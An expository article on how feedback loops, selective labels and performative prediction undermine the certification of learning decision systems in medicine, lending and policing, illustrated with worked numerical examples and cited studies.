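# Certifying decision systems that learn from the results of their own actions

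## How decision systems that learn in use work, and how fixed ones are certified

Hospitals, banks and insurers use software that makes predictions from facts about people and uses those predictions to decide whom to treat early, whom to lend to or what premium to charge. Some operators update these decision systems during use with data that the systems' own decisions helped to produce. We call systems updated in this way learning-in-the-loop systems.

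Certification means documented evidence, accepted by a regulator or other independent body, that a system stays within stated limits of error or harm in a stated use. The usual ways of producing this evidence suit things that don't change, such as a drug with a fixed formula or a model whose parameters (the numbers set during training) stay as they were on the day of approval. A learning-in-the-loop system keeps changing as it is used. A harder problem is that its own decisions partly determine the records anyone would use to judge it.

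### One turn of the loop

Suppose a hospital uses a model to score emergency patients for sepsis, the body's life-threatening reaction to an infection. The model uses one patient's health record to estimate a 22% risk. This is above the hospital's alarm threshold of 15%, so a flag appears on the screen, and a doctor orders a blood culture and starts antibiotics. (Healthcare Dive describes a similar commercial product that uses the patient's complaint, laboratory values, vital signs, procedures and medications to post a flag such as "sepsis risk high".) Two days later the record shows no sepsis. At the end of the month the hospital adds this patient and all the others to its training data and refits the model. The next patient with exactly the same readings may get a different score.

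Odeh-Couvertier, Zayas-Cabán and colleagues (2025), in *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction models*, write the same sequence in symbols. Patient *i* has characteristics X<sub>i</sub>, from which the current model estimates a risk R<sub>i</sub>. If R<sub>i</sub> reaches the threshold C<sub>i</sub>, staff take the action (A<sub>i</sub> = 1); otherwise they do not (A<sub>i</sub> = 0). The outcome Y<sub>i</sub> is observed later. Both the model and the threshold may change from one patient to the next.

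A moving threshold alone can make a system treat identical patients differently. In one of their simulations, a heart-disease prevention programme refers those of the first 400 patients whose predicted risk exceeds 10%, then resets the threshold every 100 patients to refer 30% of them. The threshold rises and settles at about 18%. The programme therefore refers a patient with a 15% risk early on but not an identical patient later.

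A policy is the rule that turns what is known about a case into an action, or into probabilities of actions. The simplest policy is a prediction plus a cut-off, and *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) uses this structure for lending and insurance too. In a real hospital, the policy also includes the staff, who can ignore the model's flags. The policy can therefore change even if the model doesn't, for instance when doctors get tired of false alarms.

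A potential outcome is the outcome a case would have under a given action, whether or not anyone took that action. Each patient in the sepsis example has two potential outcomes, Y<sub>i</sub>(1) with early antibiotics and Y<sub>i</sub>(0) without them, but the hospital records only one. It knows that the patient above was treated and did not develop sepsis. It does not know whether the antibiotics prevented sepsis or the patient would not have developed it anyway, and the label in the training data is "no sepsis" either way.

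### Locked, retrained at intervals, updated continuously

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews medical software, drew the basic distinction between locked and adaptive algorithms in a 2019 discussion paper, the *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications*, which deals with changes to medical software that uses AI. A locked algorithm does not change with use and gives the same result each time it gets the same input. An adaptive algorithm changes in two stages. It first "learns" from new data how its behaviour should change, and the "update" happens when the new version goes live. Between the two stages, someone can check the new version before it is used on patients.

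A locked model is one whose parameters do not change after approval. Nearly all medical AI on the market is locked. In *AEGIS*, Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) count over 1,500 devices with FDA clearance or authorization as of June 2026 and describe marketed devices as generally locked. China's regulator does not allow adaptive learning while a device is in use, according to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*. In finance, a credit scorecard is locked between redevelopments.

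Other systems stay fixed for months and then get a new version trained on a fresh batch of records. A hospital may recalibrate a risk score every year on recent patients, and a lender may refit its default model once enough new loans have been repaid or have defaulted. Afdideh and colleagues retrained a sepsis model five times as its training set grew from 8,134 to 16,268 records, and tested every version on the same 4,067 patients. Sensitivity, the share of sepsis cases that the model catches, rose from 0.723 to between 0.742 and 0.753. The records came from a public archive, and no doctor had treated those patients on the model's advice, so the study did not test retraining on data that the model had influenced.

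*Diverging regulatory DNA in adaptive medical AI* describes continuous updating as changing a system's parameters in near real time, which leaves no pause between versions. The paper distinguishes this from scheduled releases because the frequency of change affects how much oversight is possible. In *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, Challen, Denny and colleagues (2019) cite financial trading as one area where systems continuously evolve their strategies. For medicine, they had to invent examples, such as a pump that learns by itself how to dose the blood thinner heparin.

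Their heparin pump also illustrates exploration, taking actions that do not currently look best in order to learn their results. The pump might try dangerously large doses to find out whether they bring the patient's clotting under control faster. Exploration is separate from the speed of updating, so a system that updates every second may still never try anything new. Exploration is useful because a learner that influences which data it gets can learn from far less data, but Zhu (2023) notes in *Interactive Machine Learning* that trial and error can be expensive or risky when the stakes are high.

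### How a locked model is certified

The order in which FDA (2024) allowed the Sepsis ImmunoScore onto the US market is a good example of certification. It covers Prenosis's product only for patients in an emergency department or hospital whose doctors suspect sepsis and have ordered a blood culture. The score estimates the risk of sepsis within 24 hours. Staff should not rely on it alone or use it to track a patient's response to treatment. For this product and later ones of its type, FDA requires a test on data separate from the training data, from a representative group of patients, with a clinically justified way of deciding who had sepsis. The maker must also monitor performance after release.

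According to the agency's decision summary, which the medical-software firm Innolitics reposts in *Sepsis ImmunoScore*, Prenosis trained the model on 2,366 patients from three sites, locked it, and tested it on 746 patients from three independent hospitals. The main measure of accuracy was the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would give 0.5. The goal was an AUROC above 0.75, and the model achieved 0.81.

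The hospitals did not routinely measure two of the score's 22 inputs, so a laboratory measured them afterwards from frozen blood samples. Doctors therefore could not have acted on the score while treating these patients. This made it a clean test of prediction, because the model had not affected the patients' care, but it does not show what happens once doctors start to act on the score.

A randomized trial can measure the effect of using a clinical risk score in care, as well as the accuracy of its predictions. It assigns patients or wards by chance to care with or without the score and compares how the patients fare. Such trials are rare. According to Odeh-Couvertier and colleagues, only a small fraction of publications on clinical risk models evaluate the impact on patients, and trials are often too expensive, slow and rigid for models that keep changing.

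Certification also involves more judgement than the word suggests. In April 2026 FDA cleared a second sepsis product, from the company Bayesian Health. FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* record shows no authorized plan for later changes to it. According to the test data that Innolitics reposts, the goal was agreement with the reference diagnosis above 80% at the lower end of the 95% confidence interval, for both positive and negative cases. Per hospital stay, the device reached 89.5% on negative cases and 79.4% on positive cases, with an interval from 74.2% to 84.6% for the positives. FDA cleared the device even though, on those figures, it missed the goal for positive cases.

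### What 3,000 clean tests prove

Suppose the hospital's sepsis model goes through 3,000 test cases without a failure, which the testers defined beforehand as any error above a certain level of seriousness. If the true failure rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)<sup>3000</sup>. When *p* is 0.1%, this is 0.999<sup>3000</sup>, or about 4.97%, and a higher failure rate would make it smaller. So the testers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%.

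A shortcut called the "rule of three" puts the upper limit on the failure rate at roughly 3/*n* after *n* tests without a failure. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* explains the rule to surgeons, credits it to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley, and warns against assuming that a technique is safe because nothing has gone wrong yet. A single failure in the 3,000 tests would raise the limit to about 0.16%.

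The number of failure-free tests needed rises quickly as the permitted error rate falls. George Pappas, who chaired a US National Academies committee on machine learning in safety-critical systems, says in Frueh (2025), *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*, that such systems need error rates around one in a billion, while machine-learning researchers may be happy with 95 or 97 percent accuracy. By the rule of three, demonstrating an error rate of one in a billion takes three billion tests without a failure.

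The 0.1% figure is also an average over the mix of cases in the test. If 150 of the 3,000 test patients were on dialysis, their results alone show only that the failure rate for dialysis patients is below 2%. A hospital that opens a large dialysis unit can therefore no longer rely on the 0.1% figure.

The textbook conditions for the rule, as O'Reilly's *Case Summary* states them, are independent events, two possible outcomes and a constant probability. For a decision system in use, they come down to four assumptions, and the loop breaks every one:

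- The system stays the same. After the first update, the 3,000 results describe a version that the hospital no longer runs.
- Future cases come from the same source as the test cases. When they do not, the term is distribution shift: a change in the mix of cases, or in how their characteristics relate to their outcomes. The loop produces such shifts itself, because early treatment changes what becomes of patients with high scores.
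- Every outcome can be seen. If a low score persuades a doctor to skip the blood culture, a missed infection can enter the records as a healthy patient.
- Cases are independent. In the loop, the treatment and outcome of earlier patients shape the model that scores later ones.

Other changes, such as a new disease or a new laboratory machine, also break the first two assumptions. Chakraborty (2026), in *Beyond P-Values*, argues that classical clinical statistics depends on a stable source of data, a fixed quantity to measure and a single validation before release, and that learning systems undermine all three. In Chakraborty's simulation, a model runs for 12 months while the frequency of the outcome gradually changes. The AUROC stays at about 0.83, but the average gap between predicted and true risks grows from 0.02 to 0.12, so anyone monitoring only the AUROC would miss the problem. The simulation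 is a simple one, but a hospital that acts when predicted risk crosses a fixed threshold relies on those predictions being close to the true risks.

Independence gets less attention than it deserves. Ordinary tests already violate it slightly. Bayesian Health's test, for example, used 7,732 hospital stays by 7,298 patients, so some people were counted more than once. If the 3,000 clean tests came from 1,000 patients who each visited three times and got the same result each time, the correct limit would be 0.3%. The loop creates a much stronger dependence. Odeh-Couvertier and colleagues write the third patient's risk score as R<sub>3</sub>(a<sub>1:2</sub>), which depends on what staff did to the first two patients. One bad update can affect everyone who arrives after it, so a thousand patients scored by the same faulty version provide closer to one piece of evidence about the updating process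 than a thousand.

### Locked models change their surroundings too

A locked model can still be part of a feedback loop. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) says a feedback loop exists when a model's training or validation data depend on decisions that followed from its earlier predictions. A hospital that never retrains its model but checks its accuracy every year meets this definition through its validation data.

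These systems can have a large effect on patients. CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* reports on a 2022 study of Bayesian Health's system that covered more than 764,000 patient encounters at five US hospitals. Sepsis patients were 18% less likely to die in hospital when clinicians acted on the system's alerts. Some of that difference may reflect which alerts clinicians chose to act on, rather than the effect of acting on them. But if acting on the alerts caused even part of it, the hospitals' records from after the launch reflect different conditions from the records before it.

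If the model at the hospital with the 15% threshold is locked and exactly right, then of every 100 patients with a score of 22%, 22 would develop sepsis without early treatment. The model flags all 100, staff treat them, and only 12 develop it. Anyone who compares the predictions with the records will conclude that the model overstates the risk by ten percentage points, even though it is working as intended. Because the model is locked, it keeps flagging such patients. But three years later, the maker trains a successor on the hospital's recent records. The successor learns that these patients have a 12% risk, which is below the threshold, so they lose the flag that was protecting them.

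## Decisions that hide outcomes from the learner

A bank that refuses a loan never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it. It sees repayments and defaults only from the people it accepted, and it trains its next model on those people alone. Researchers call such outcomes selective labels because they exist only for cases that received a certain decision. Bail decisions have the same problem, since a judge can learn whether a defendant would reoffend before trial only by releasing that defendant. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that over 60% of the US population lives in places where judges use risk scores for these decisions.

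### How a bank shuts out good borrowers

Suppose a bank knows nothing about a group of applicants, such as self-employed people under 25. It makes ten trial loans to them and will keep lending as long as its estimate of the group's repayment rate is at least 80%. The true rate is 90%, but there is a 7% chance that seven or fewer of the ten borrowers repay. In that case the bank estimates the rate at 70% or lower and stops lending to the group. It then gets no new repayment data from the group, so retraining the model every month doesn't correct the estimate.

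A bank that learns this way corrects its optimistic errors but keeps its pessimistic ones. If a group truly repays only 70% of the time, there is a 38% chance that at least eight of the ten trial loans are repaid and the bank keeps lending. Later defaults then lower its estimate of the repayment rate.

At a 7% risk per group, a bank that tries out twenty such groups of good borrowers has about a 77% chance of wrongly dropping at least one. Rechecking after every loan raises the risk, since one more default is enough to exclude a group that has repaid eight loans out of ten. Making fifty trial loans instead of ten would cut each group's risk at the first check to about 1%.

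The bank's own performance reports won't reveal the problem, because a group without loans contributes no errors. In *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems*, Chien, Roberts and Ustun (2023) simulated a lender that retrains its model over 12 periods, with 100 new applicants in each. One group made up 15% of applicants, and the first training set contained none of its good borrowers. The lender approved nobody from this group in any period, whereas a second lender that started with representative data approved 58.6% of the group. The first lender's model had an AUROC of 0.795 on the lender's own records but 0.671 on an unbiased sample of all applicants. The second lender's model had 0.779 on its own records and 0.777 on the unbiased sample. Using only their own records, the first lender would therefore have reported the higher AUROC, even though its model was worse.

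A single change to the approval threshold can cause the same problem as bad starting data. In another of their simulations, the lender made one such change, in the first period, and every later model refused the whole group. A bank that becomes cautious for a single quarter during a recession could therefore exclude people for much longer.

Employers can stop learning about a group without being prejudiced against it. *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (Komiyama and Noda, 2020) models firms that only want the most skilled worker and share all their hiring records. The majority and minority groups are equally skilled, but firms have to learn how to read each group's CVs and references. If an unlucky early estimate makes minority candidates look worse, firms stop hiring them and the estimate never improves. When the groups are of equal size, the total loss from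 poor hiring grows roughly with the square root of the number of hires, so the loss per hire shrinks towards zero. When the sizes differ, the expected loss grows in proportion to the number of hires, so the market as a whole never learns.

A lender that keeps refusing a group may eventually stop receiving even applications from it. In the lending simulator in *Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026), repeatedly refused groups apply less often. Under one common fairness rule, 15 to 26% of each group never got a loan, and women gradually stopped applying.

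### How police patrols feed on their own records

Lenders lose data by refusing people. Police lose it by being somewhere else. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, show what follows with an urn that contains red balls for area A and black balls for area B. The share of red balls represents the police's current belief about A's share of crime. Each day has three steps:

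1. The police draw a ball, put it back, and send their only officer to the area with that colour.
2. The officer comes across a crime with probability λ<sub>A</sub> in area A or λ<sub>B</sub> in area B.
3. If the officer finds a crime, the police add another ball of that colour. Otherwise the urn stays as it is.

Crime in the area without an officer adds no ball to the urn. If both areas have the same crime rate, the share of red balls settles at a value that depends on the starting balls and the luck of the early draws. Starting from one ball of each colour, a final split near 95 to 5 is as likely as one near 50 to 50.

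Let the rates be 10% in A and 11% in B. If *x* is the share of red balls, the next ball that the police add is red with probability *x*λ<sub>A</sub> / (*x*λ<sub>A</sub> + (1 − *x*)λ<sub>B</sub>). When *x* is 50%, this gives 47.6%, which is A's true share of crime. But once the urn is 47.6% red, the formula gives 45.2%. The police are now counting B's extra crime twice, because B has a higher crime rate and they also patrol it more often. The probability is always below the current share, so the share keeps falling. Ensign and colleagues prove that in the long run every patrol goes to B.

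With a gap this small, the drift would take a very long time, so the team also ran the urn with estimates of drug use in Oakland, California, where two areas had 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day. Patrols allocated in proportion to crime would spend 56.7% of their time in the first area. Over 1,000 simulated days, the urn shifted to sending patrols to the first area all the time, even with old records gradually disappearing.

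Residents report incidents from both areas wherever the officer is, and these reports soften the effect. They can't remove it entirely, as Ensign and colleagues stress, but their formula implies that the remaining error can be modest. If reported and discovered incidents count equally, the first Oakland area ends up with about 60% of patrols instead of 56.7%. If discovered incidents get 90% of the weight, it ends up with about 78%. The results were worse when they simulated PredPol, a commercial system that predicts crime from past incidents much as seismologists predict aftershocks. Its patrol shares swung widely from run to run, and it still seemed prone to runaway feedback with many resident reports in the data.

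Their correction discards discovered incidents in proportion to how often police visit the area. If 90% of patrols go to A, the police drop 90% of the incidents discovered there and 10% of those discovered in B. They keep the reports from residents. A red ball then enters the urn with probability *x*λ<sub>A</sub>(1 − *x*) and a black one with probability (1 − *x*)λ<sub>B</sub>*x*, so red and black balls are added in the ratio of the true crime rates. The correction only filters the inputs, so a police force could apply it to software it can't inspect. In the PredPol simulations, it brought patrols close to the right shares on average, but with a lot of noise. With a 90–10 split and equal crime rates, it discards 82% of what officers discover, and it needs some patrols to keep visiting both areas.

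The analysis assumes that officers and residents record crime at its true rate, and later work has mostly disputed that assumption. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) cites research from Kensington, where complaints from middle-class residents were more likely to reach the police records. Police tended to reject reports from white working-class residents, and people in racially mixed communities were less willing to report crime. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) gives the same warning about systems that use only resident reports. A correction that treats resident reports as the truth would build in these differences.

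Simulation provides more evidence for the loop itself. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) modelled Baltimore and found that patrols were more evenly spread on the first day than about a year later. Evidence from real cities is harder to interpret. Journalists at The Markup found that crime predictions in US cities were often orders of magnitude higher for neighbourhoods that weren't predominantly white, but skewed records from before the software arrived could produce that pattern without any runaway feedback.

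### Blocked payments and untested patients

A payment company that blocks a card transaction usually can't tell whether the transaction was fraudulent. *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning in E-Commerce Payment Fraud* (2026) notes that a false block harms a legitimate buyer, while missed fraud harms sellers and the platform. Of these two errors, only missed fraud is likely to show up in the company's data.

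*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that in medicine, a label based on the final diagnosis exists only for patients whom doctors tested. A bank knows which labels are missing, but in hospital records an untested patient can be mistaken for a healthy one, as with the skipped blood culture earlier. Treatment can hide outcomes too. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) examines predicting neurological recovery, where treatment decisions determine which patients have a recorded outcome. For the others, the study relies on experts' judgements of what would have happened, which it treats as imperfect guesses.

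### How wrong tests on accepted cases can be

Measuring the error requires outcomes for people a lender would normally refuse, and lenders rarely have them. The best recent evidence comes from Monedo, an online lender that approved 1,967 micro-loan applications in Spain at random. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) reports that borrowers fell at least three months behind on 66% of these loans, compared with 39% of the loans Monedo had approved in the usual way.

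The study's data contain too few refused applications to explain the whole gap. Even if all 18,047 had gone bad, the overall bad rate would have been only 58%. The data most likely omit many refusals, since Monedo historically accepted only 20–40% of applicants.

Kozodoi and colleagues then trained a scoring model on the accepted loans and tried to predict its performance on the random sample, where its AUROC was about 0.80. Estimates from accepted loans alone were typically 0.12 too high. The best and worst of the ten training methods they tried differed by 0.15, so an error of 0.12 could easily lead a lender to buy the wrong model.

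Hiding outcomes can also reverse the ranking of models. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) compared three models by their average error on the worst-predicted 5% of cases, using 390,644 applications to the US lender LendingClub, of which 53,367 became loans with known outcomes. A model that gave defaults extra weight ranked first on the issued loans but last on all applicants. The figures for all applicants are estimates, and nearly half the applicants had credit scores below 660, where LendingClub had issued no loans. The true ranking is therefore unknown, but it clearly can't be inferred from the ranking on issued loans.

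Missing outcomes also distort fairness measures. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) found that testing on funded applicants overstated the performance of some credit models and understated the disparities between groups for all of them. Equality of opportunity, a common measure, compares the chances of approval for creditworthy people in two groups. It is useless when calculated only on accepted people because, as Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) point out in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, the lender accepted all of them, so the gap is always zero.

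A lender can fill in the missing outcomes with predictions, but this introduces new errors. Valdrighi and colleagues show that the measured gap in creditworthiness between two groups is wrong by *r*<sub>1</sub>ε<sub>1</sub> − *r*<sub>0</sub>ε<sub>0</sub>, where *r* is the share of a group that the lender refuses and ε is the average error of the predictions about those people. For example, a lender might refuse 50% of one group and 20% of another that is equally creditworthy. If its predictions are ten percentage points too pessimistic about refused people in both groups, it will measure a false gap of three percentage points.

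Over many rounds this becomes dangerous, because an algorithm designed to shrink the measured gap can do so by exploiting the prediction error. In every period, the proposed algorithm limits the measured gap and the possible error to half the tolerated gap each. It also encourages exploration to improve the predictions. In simulations based partly on real data, it did about as well as an algorithm with access to every label.

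### Getting more out of the existing records

The cheapest remedy is reweighting, which gives more weight to accepted applicants who resemble the refused ones. (The section on measuring performance from data the learner chose gives the formula for the weights.) Reweighting works only if accepted and refused people with the same recorded characteristics would repay equally often (missing at random) and every kind of applicant had some chance of acceptance (overlap). A bank with a strict cut-off violates overlap because it accepts no one below the cut-off. In the example of the ten trial loans, the bank has no recent borrowers from the excluded group to reweight.

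On the Monedo data, reweighting was no better than ignoring the refused applicants. Its AUROC estimates were off by 0.128, compared with 0.123 when those applicants were ignored. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) combines this kind of correction with one for a change in the population, but it too deals with labels whose availability depends on recorded features.

Lenders have long tried to guess whether the applicants they refused would have repaid, a practice called reject inference. Crude guesses make predictions worse. On the Monedo data, labelling every refused applicant as bad lowered the AUROC from 0.80 to 0.67. The best method raised it from 0.80 to 0.82 and reduced the share of bad loans among those a lender would accept from 23.9% to 22.1%.

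Guessing the missing outcomes worked much better for testing models than for training them. Kozodoi and colleagues drew the outcomes at random many times, using an earlier model's scores for the refused applicants as probabilities, and averaged the results. The error in the AUROC fell to 0.011. They could confirm this only because Monedo had made the random loans.

*The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) is more pessimistic. It reanalyses 9,780 credit applications to a German bank, which accepted 4,000 and saw 169 of those default, and concludes that the data can't identify what reject inference is supposed to correct. It also reports Scarone and Baeza-Yates's finding that, under repeated retraining, reject inference can raise accuracy while recall (sensitivity) collapses. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* shows by example that if decisions also change outcomes, retraining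 on accepted cases alone can end arbitrarily far from the model it should settle on.

Bounds are the lowest and highest values that fit the data, so computing them doesn't require guessing the hidden outcomes. Suppose a bank approves 60% of applicants and 90% of those repay. The repayment rate for all applicants is then between 54%, if none of the refused applicants would have repaid, and 94%, if all of them would have. A bigger sample doesn't narrow this range, but an assumption about the refused applicants can. Mansouri assumes that the odds of an outcome differ by at most a factor of Γ between hidden and visible cases with the same recorded characteristics. Γ = 1 means no difference, which is the missing-at-random assumption again. With Γ = 2, the range in the example shrinks to 87–92%. Γ can't be estimated from the bank's records, so anyone who certifies a model on this basis has to defend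 the choice with outside knowledge.

In one of Mansouri's simulations, raising the sample from 1,000 to 100,000 cases cut the width of the reported range from 0.614 to 0.147, but even unlimited data would leave a width of 0.095. Another test hid about 55% of the known outcomes of LendingClub loans and compared models in pairs. When the method assumed no hidden difference, it picked a winner in all 120 comparisons and was wrong in 16. With Γ set to the true value of 3, it picked the right winner in 37 of the 60 comparisons that used the worst 5% of cases and picked no winner in the other 23. A regulator should prefer a method that leaves some comparisons undecided to one that sometimes picks the wrong winner, even though undecided comparisons are less convenient.

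Mansouri also shows which hidden outcomes are most worth finding. Revealing about 16% of them, chosen by how much each could change the result, removed a median 61% of the ambiguity, while revealing a random 16% removed only 16%. This works only for outcomes that already exist somewhere, such as the records of a patient who went to another hospital, and not for those that never occurred, such as the repayment of a loan that no one made.

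Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, use bounds to address the legal question of whether a different algorithm could be less discriminatory without being less accurate. For certain measures of accuracy and fairness, their method needs no assumption about who was selected. When the data show that the current algorithm is not among the best available, the method constructs an alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. Exact estimates still require overlap and the assumption that outcomes are missing at random. They have not yet published applications to real data.

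### Approving some cases at random

The direct way to learn about refused applicants is to accept a few of them. In the example of the ten trial loans, if nine of the next ten borrowers repay, the estimate rises to 16 out of 20 and normal lending resumes. If the group submits 500 applications a year and the lender approves a random 1% of those it would otherwise refuse, collecting those ten loans takes about two years. In the simulation by Chien and colleagues, approving a random 1% of refusals raised the true AUROC from 0.671 to 0.738 and the excluded group's approval rate from zero to 14.6%. Both were still well below the figures for the lender with representative data.

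Small groups are harder to sample. If an excluded group makes up 1% of refusals, a 1% random sample includes, on average, one of its members for every 10,000 refusals. Chien and colleagues also tried favouring applicants with the lowest predicted chance of repayment, but this puts the burden of the experiment on the people most likely to default.

About 1,300 of the 1,967 loans that Monedo issued at random went bad, some 530 more than if the company had chosen the same number of loans in its usual way. Those extra bad loans represent about $200,000 in lost principal, assuming nothing was recovered and the average loan was $375, the figure Kozodoi and colleagues use in their profit estimates. A lender can afford this loss, but the borrowers who fell behind may have been hurt more.

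Temporary subsidies and recourse are gentler ways to get the data. Komiyama and Noda propose subsidizing firms to hire from the underestimated group until they have enough records. In their model, the total subsidy barely grows with the size of the market. A lender can also offer recourse, which means telling refused applicants what to change to get approval. In the simulations by Chien and colleagues, this raised the excluded group's approval rate to 41.6%, assuming every refused applicant followed the advice. But recourse hardly improved the model when the changes had no effect on people's ability to repay.

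Critics object that random approval is unfair, and too risky when the stakes are high. Chien and colleagues acknowledge that people may read a loan offer as a sign that they can afford the loan, then default and ruin their credit record. Applicants with identical files can also get different answers, and the bank can't give them a good reason. In criminal justice, random decisions might violate the US Constitution's guarantee of equal treatment. Palit and colleagues argue that it is unethical, and incompatible with fair-lending regulation, to measure long-term harm to a protected group by deploying rules one expects to fail. They recommend simulation instead.

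Simulation can't replace the missing data, though. A simulator contains whatever repayment probabilities its builders put in, so it can't tell a bank how the bank's own refused applicants would behave. And refusing everyone isn't a neutral baseline: good borrowers in an excluded group bear a cost every year, which no report shows. Approving 1% of refusals is also a much smaller step than deploying a rule that one expects to fail. A bank can limit the damage further by keeping the loans small, telling borrowers about the experiment and not reporting their defaults to credit bureaus. It could also restrict the experiment to applicants just below the cut-off, but then it would never learn about groups that its model places far below. (A later section covers methods for keeping exploration within safe limits.)

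For lending, the objection is a reason to keep the experiment small rather than to avoid it. The objection is even weaker where the outcome already exists and someone only has to measure it. A hospital that orders blood cultures for a random 1% of patients with low sepsis scores spends some money and causes some discomfort, but it takes no treatment away from anyone. Bail is the hard case, because releasing defendants at random puts other people at risk. Researchers can instead use the differences between judges. Lenient judges release some people whom strict judges would detain, so their records contain outcomes that the strict judges' records lack. For defendants whom no judge releases, researchers can only put bounds on the outcomes.

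## Predictions that change the outcomes they predict

A bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan, and its predictions can also change whether the applicants it accepts repay. An applicant with a high predicted risk of default gets a higher interest rate, which makes the loan harder to repay and default more likely. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) uses this as an example of performative prediction, where deploying a model changes the distribution of the data that people then use to judge it.

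A prediction can change the outcome it predicts the first time anyone uses the model, before any retraining. A self-fulfilling prediction leads to actions that make the predicted outcome more likely, as in the loan example, while a self-defeating one leads to actions that make it less likely.

### A survival score and a shock alert

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example of each. The first is about ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body when the lungs fail. It is expensive and can cause serious complications, so a hospital decides not to offer it to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. A patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant gets a prediction of 9%, doesn't receive ECMO, and dies.

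Suppose that of 100 such patients, nine would survive with ECMO and none without it. A forecast that all 100 would die would have been right for 91 of them before the rule, and is right for all 100 under it. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* calls the prophecy "transformative" for the nine, because it changed the outcome, and "operative" for the other 91, because it changed only how the outcome came about. The hospital's records show 100 deaths but not which nine were avoidable. If ECMO improves, the records won't show that either, since these patients no longer get it.

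The second example is an alert for septic shock, which predicts dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. If doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone and the patient's blood pressure stays stable, the alert looks like a false alarm in the records. Balcarcel and colleagues point out that the models that prompt the most successful treatment may therefore seem the least accurate, and staff may stop trusting them. They suggest recording how often staff follow an alert. If staff usually follow an alert that seems inaccurate, it may be working.

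A deterioration index may have changed the outcomes it predicted at 11 hospitals in New Jersey. *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality* (Perry, 2026) reports that the death rate among patients the index rated as high-risk fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after the hospitals began sending its alerts to rapid response teams. The index would seem to have got worse if it were judged by how many high-risk patients died.

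### Harm that improves the accuracy figures

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves that the ECMO example is part of a general pattern. The paper starts with a cancer centre that gives palliative radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects and experts advise using it less, the centre decides to keep it for the patients most likely to live another six months. The centre builds a model that predicts survival from how fast the tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they lose the treatment, even though their tumours respond better to radiotherapy.

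In a hypothetical group of 100 patients, 50 have slow-growing tumours, and 30 of those live for at least six months with or without radiotherapy. Of the 50 with fast-growing tumours, 20 live that long with radiotherapy and only 10 without it. Withholding radiotherapy from the patients with fast-growing tumours, as the new policy does, leads to ten more deaths within six months and saves no one.

Discrimination, meaning how well a model ranks patients, is usually measured by the AUROC from the first section (many papers call it the AUC). When a model gives only two scores, the AUROC is the average of the share of survivors who had the higher score and the share of non-survivors who had the lower one. Before the new policy, both shares are 60%, so the AUROC is 0.60. Afterwards, 30 of the 40 survivors had the higher score (75%) and 40 of the 60 non-survivors had the lower one (67%), so the AUROC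 is 0.71. A centre that monitored only the AUROC would conclude that the launch had gone well.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues define two properties of a model together with its treatment threshold:

- It is *harmful* to a group if that group's outcomes are worse under the new treatment policy than under the old one.
- It is *self-fulfilling* if its AUROC after deployment is at least as high as before.

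The second definition is more technical than the everyday meaning, and it covers some models that help patients. The proof concerns a simple setting with two groups of patients, in which the mix of patients stays the same. The old policy treated either everyone or no one, and the new policy treats only the group with the higher predicted probability of the outcome. If the treatment makes that outcome more likely in both groups, the AUROC always rises, however good or bad the model was at the start, so a high AUROC in earlier tests does not rule this out.

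Since only one group's treatment changes, any change in the AUROC must come from that group. This makes it possible to work out whether the new policy did harm:

| The model predicts | Old policy | New policy | If the AUROC rises | If the AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A good outcome, such as survival | Treat everyone | Treat only patients with a good outlook | Harm | Benefit |
| A good outcome, such as survival | Treat no one | Treat only patients with a good outlook | Benefit | Harm |
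| A bad outcome, such as a heart attack | Treat everyone | Treat only high-risk patients | Benefit | Harm |
| A bad outcome, such as a heart attack | Treat no one | Treat only high-risk patients | Harm | Benefit |

The first row is the radiotherapy example. Patients with a good outlook get the same treatment as before, so the gap between the groups can only have grown because the others did worse. In the third row, low-risk patients lose a treatment. If the AUROC rises there, their risk must have fallen even further, so the treatment had been hurting them.

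The sepsis model from the first section belongs in the last row if nobody got early antibiotics before the launch. Suppose half the patients have a 22% risk of sepsis and the other half 5%. Early antibiotics cut the first group's risk to 12%, and the AUROC falls from 0.68 to 0.61. If antibiotics cut it to 2%, the AUROC would fall to 0.39, which is worse than random guessing. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call such cases "beneficial self-defeating" and warn that a hospital might see the lower AUROC and withdraw a model that is saving lives.

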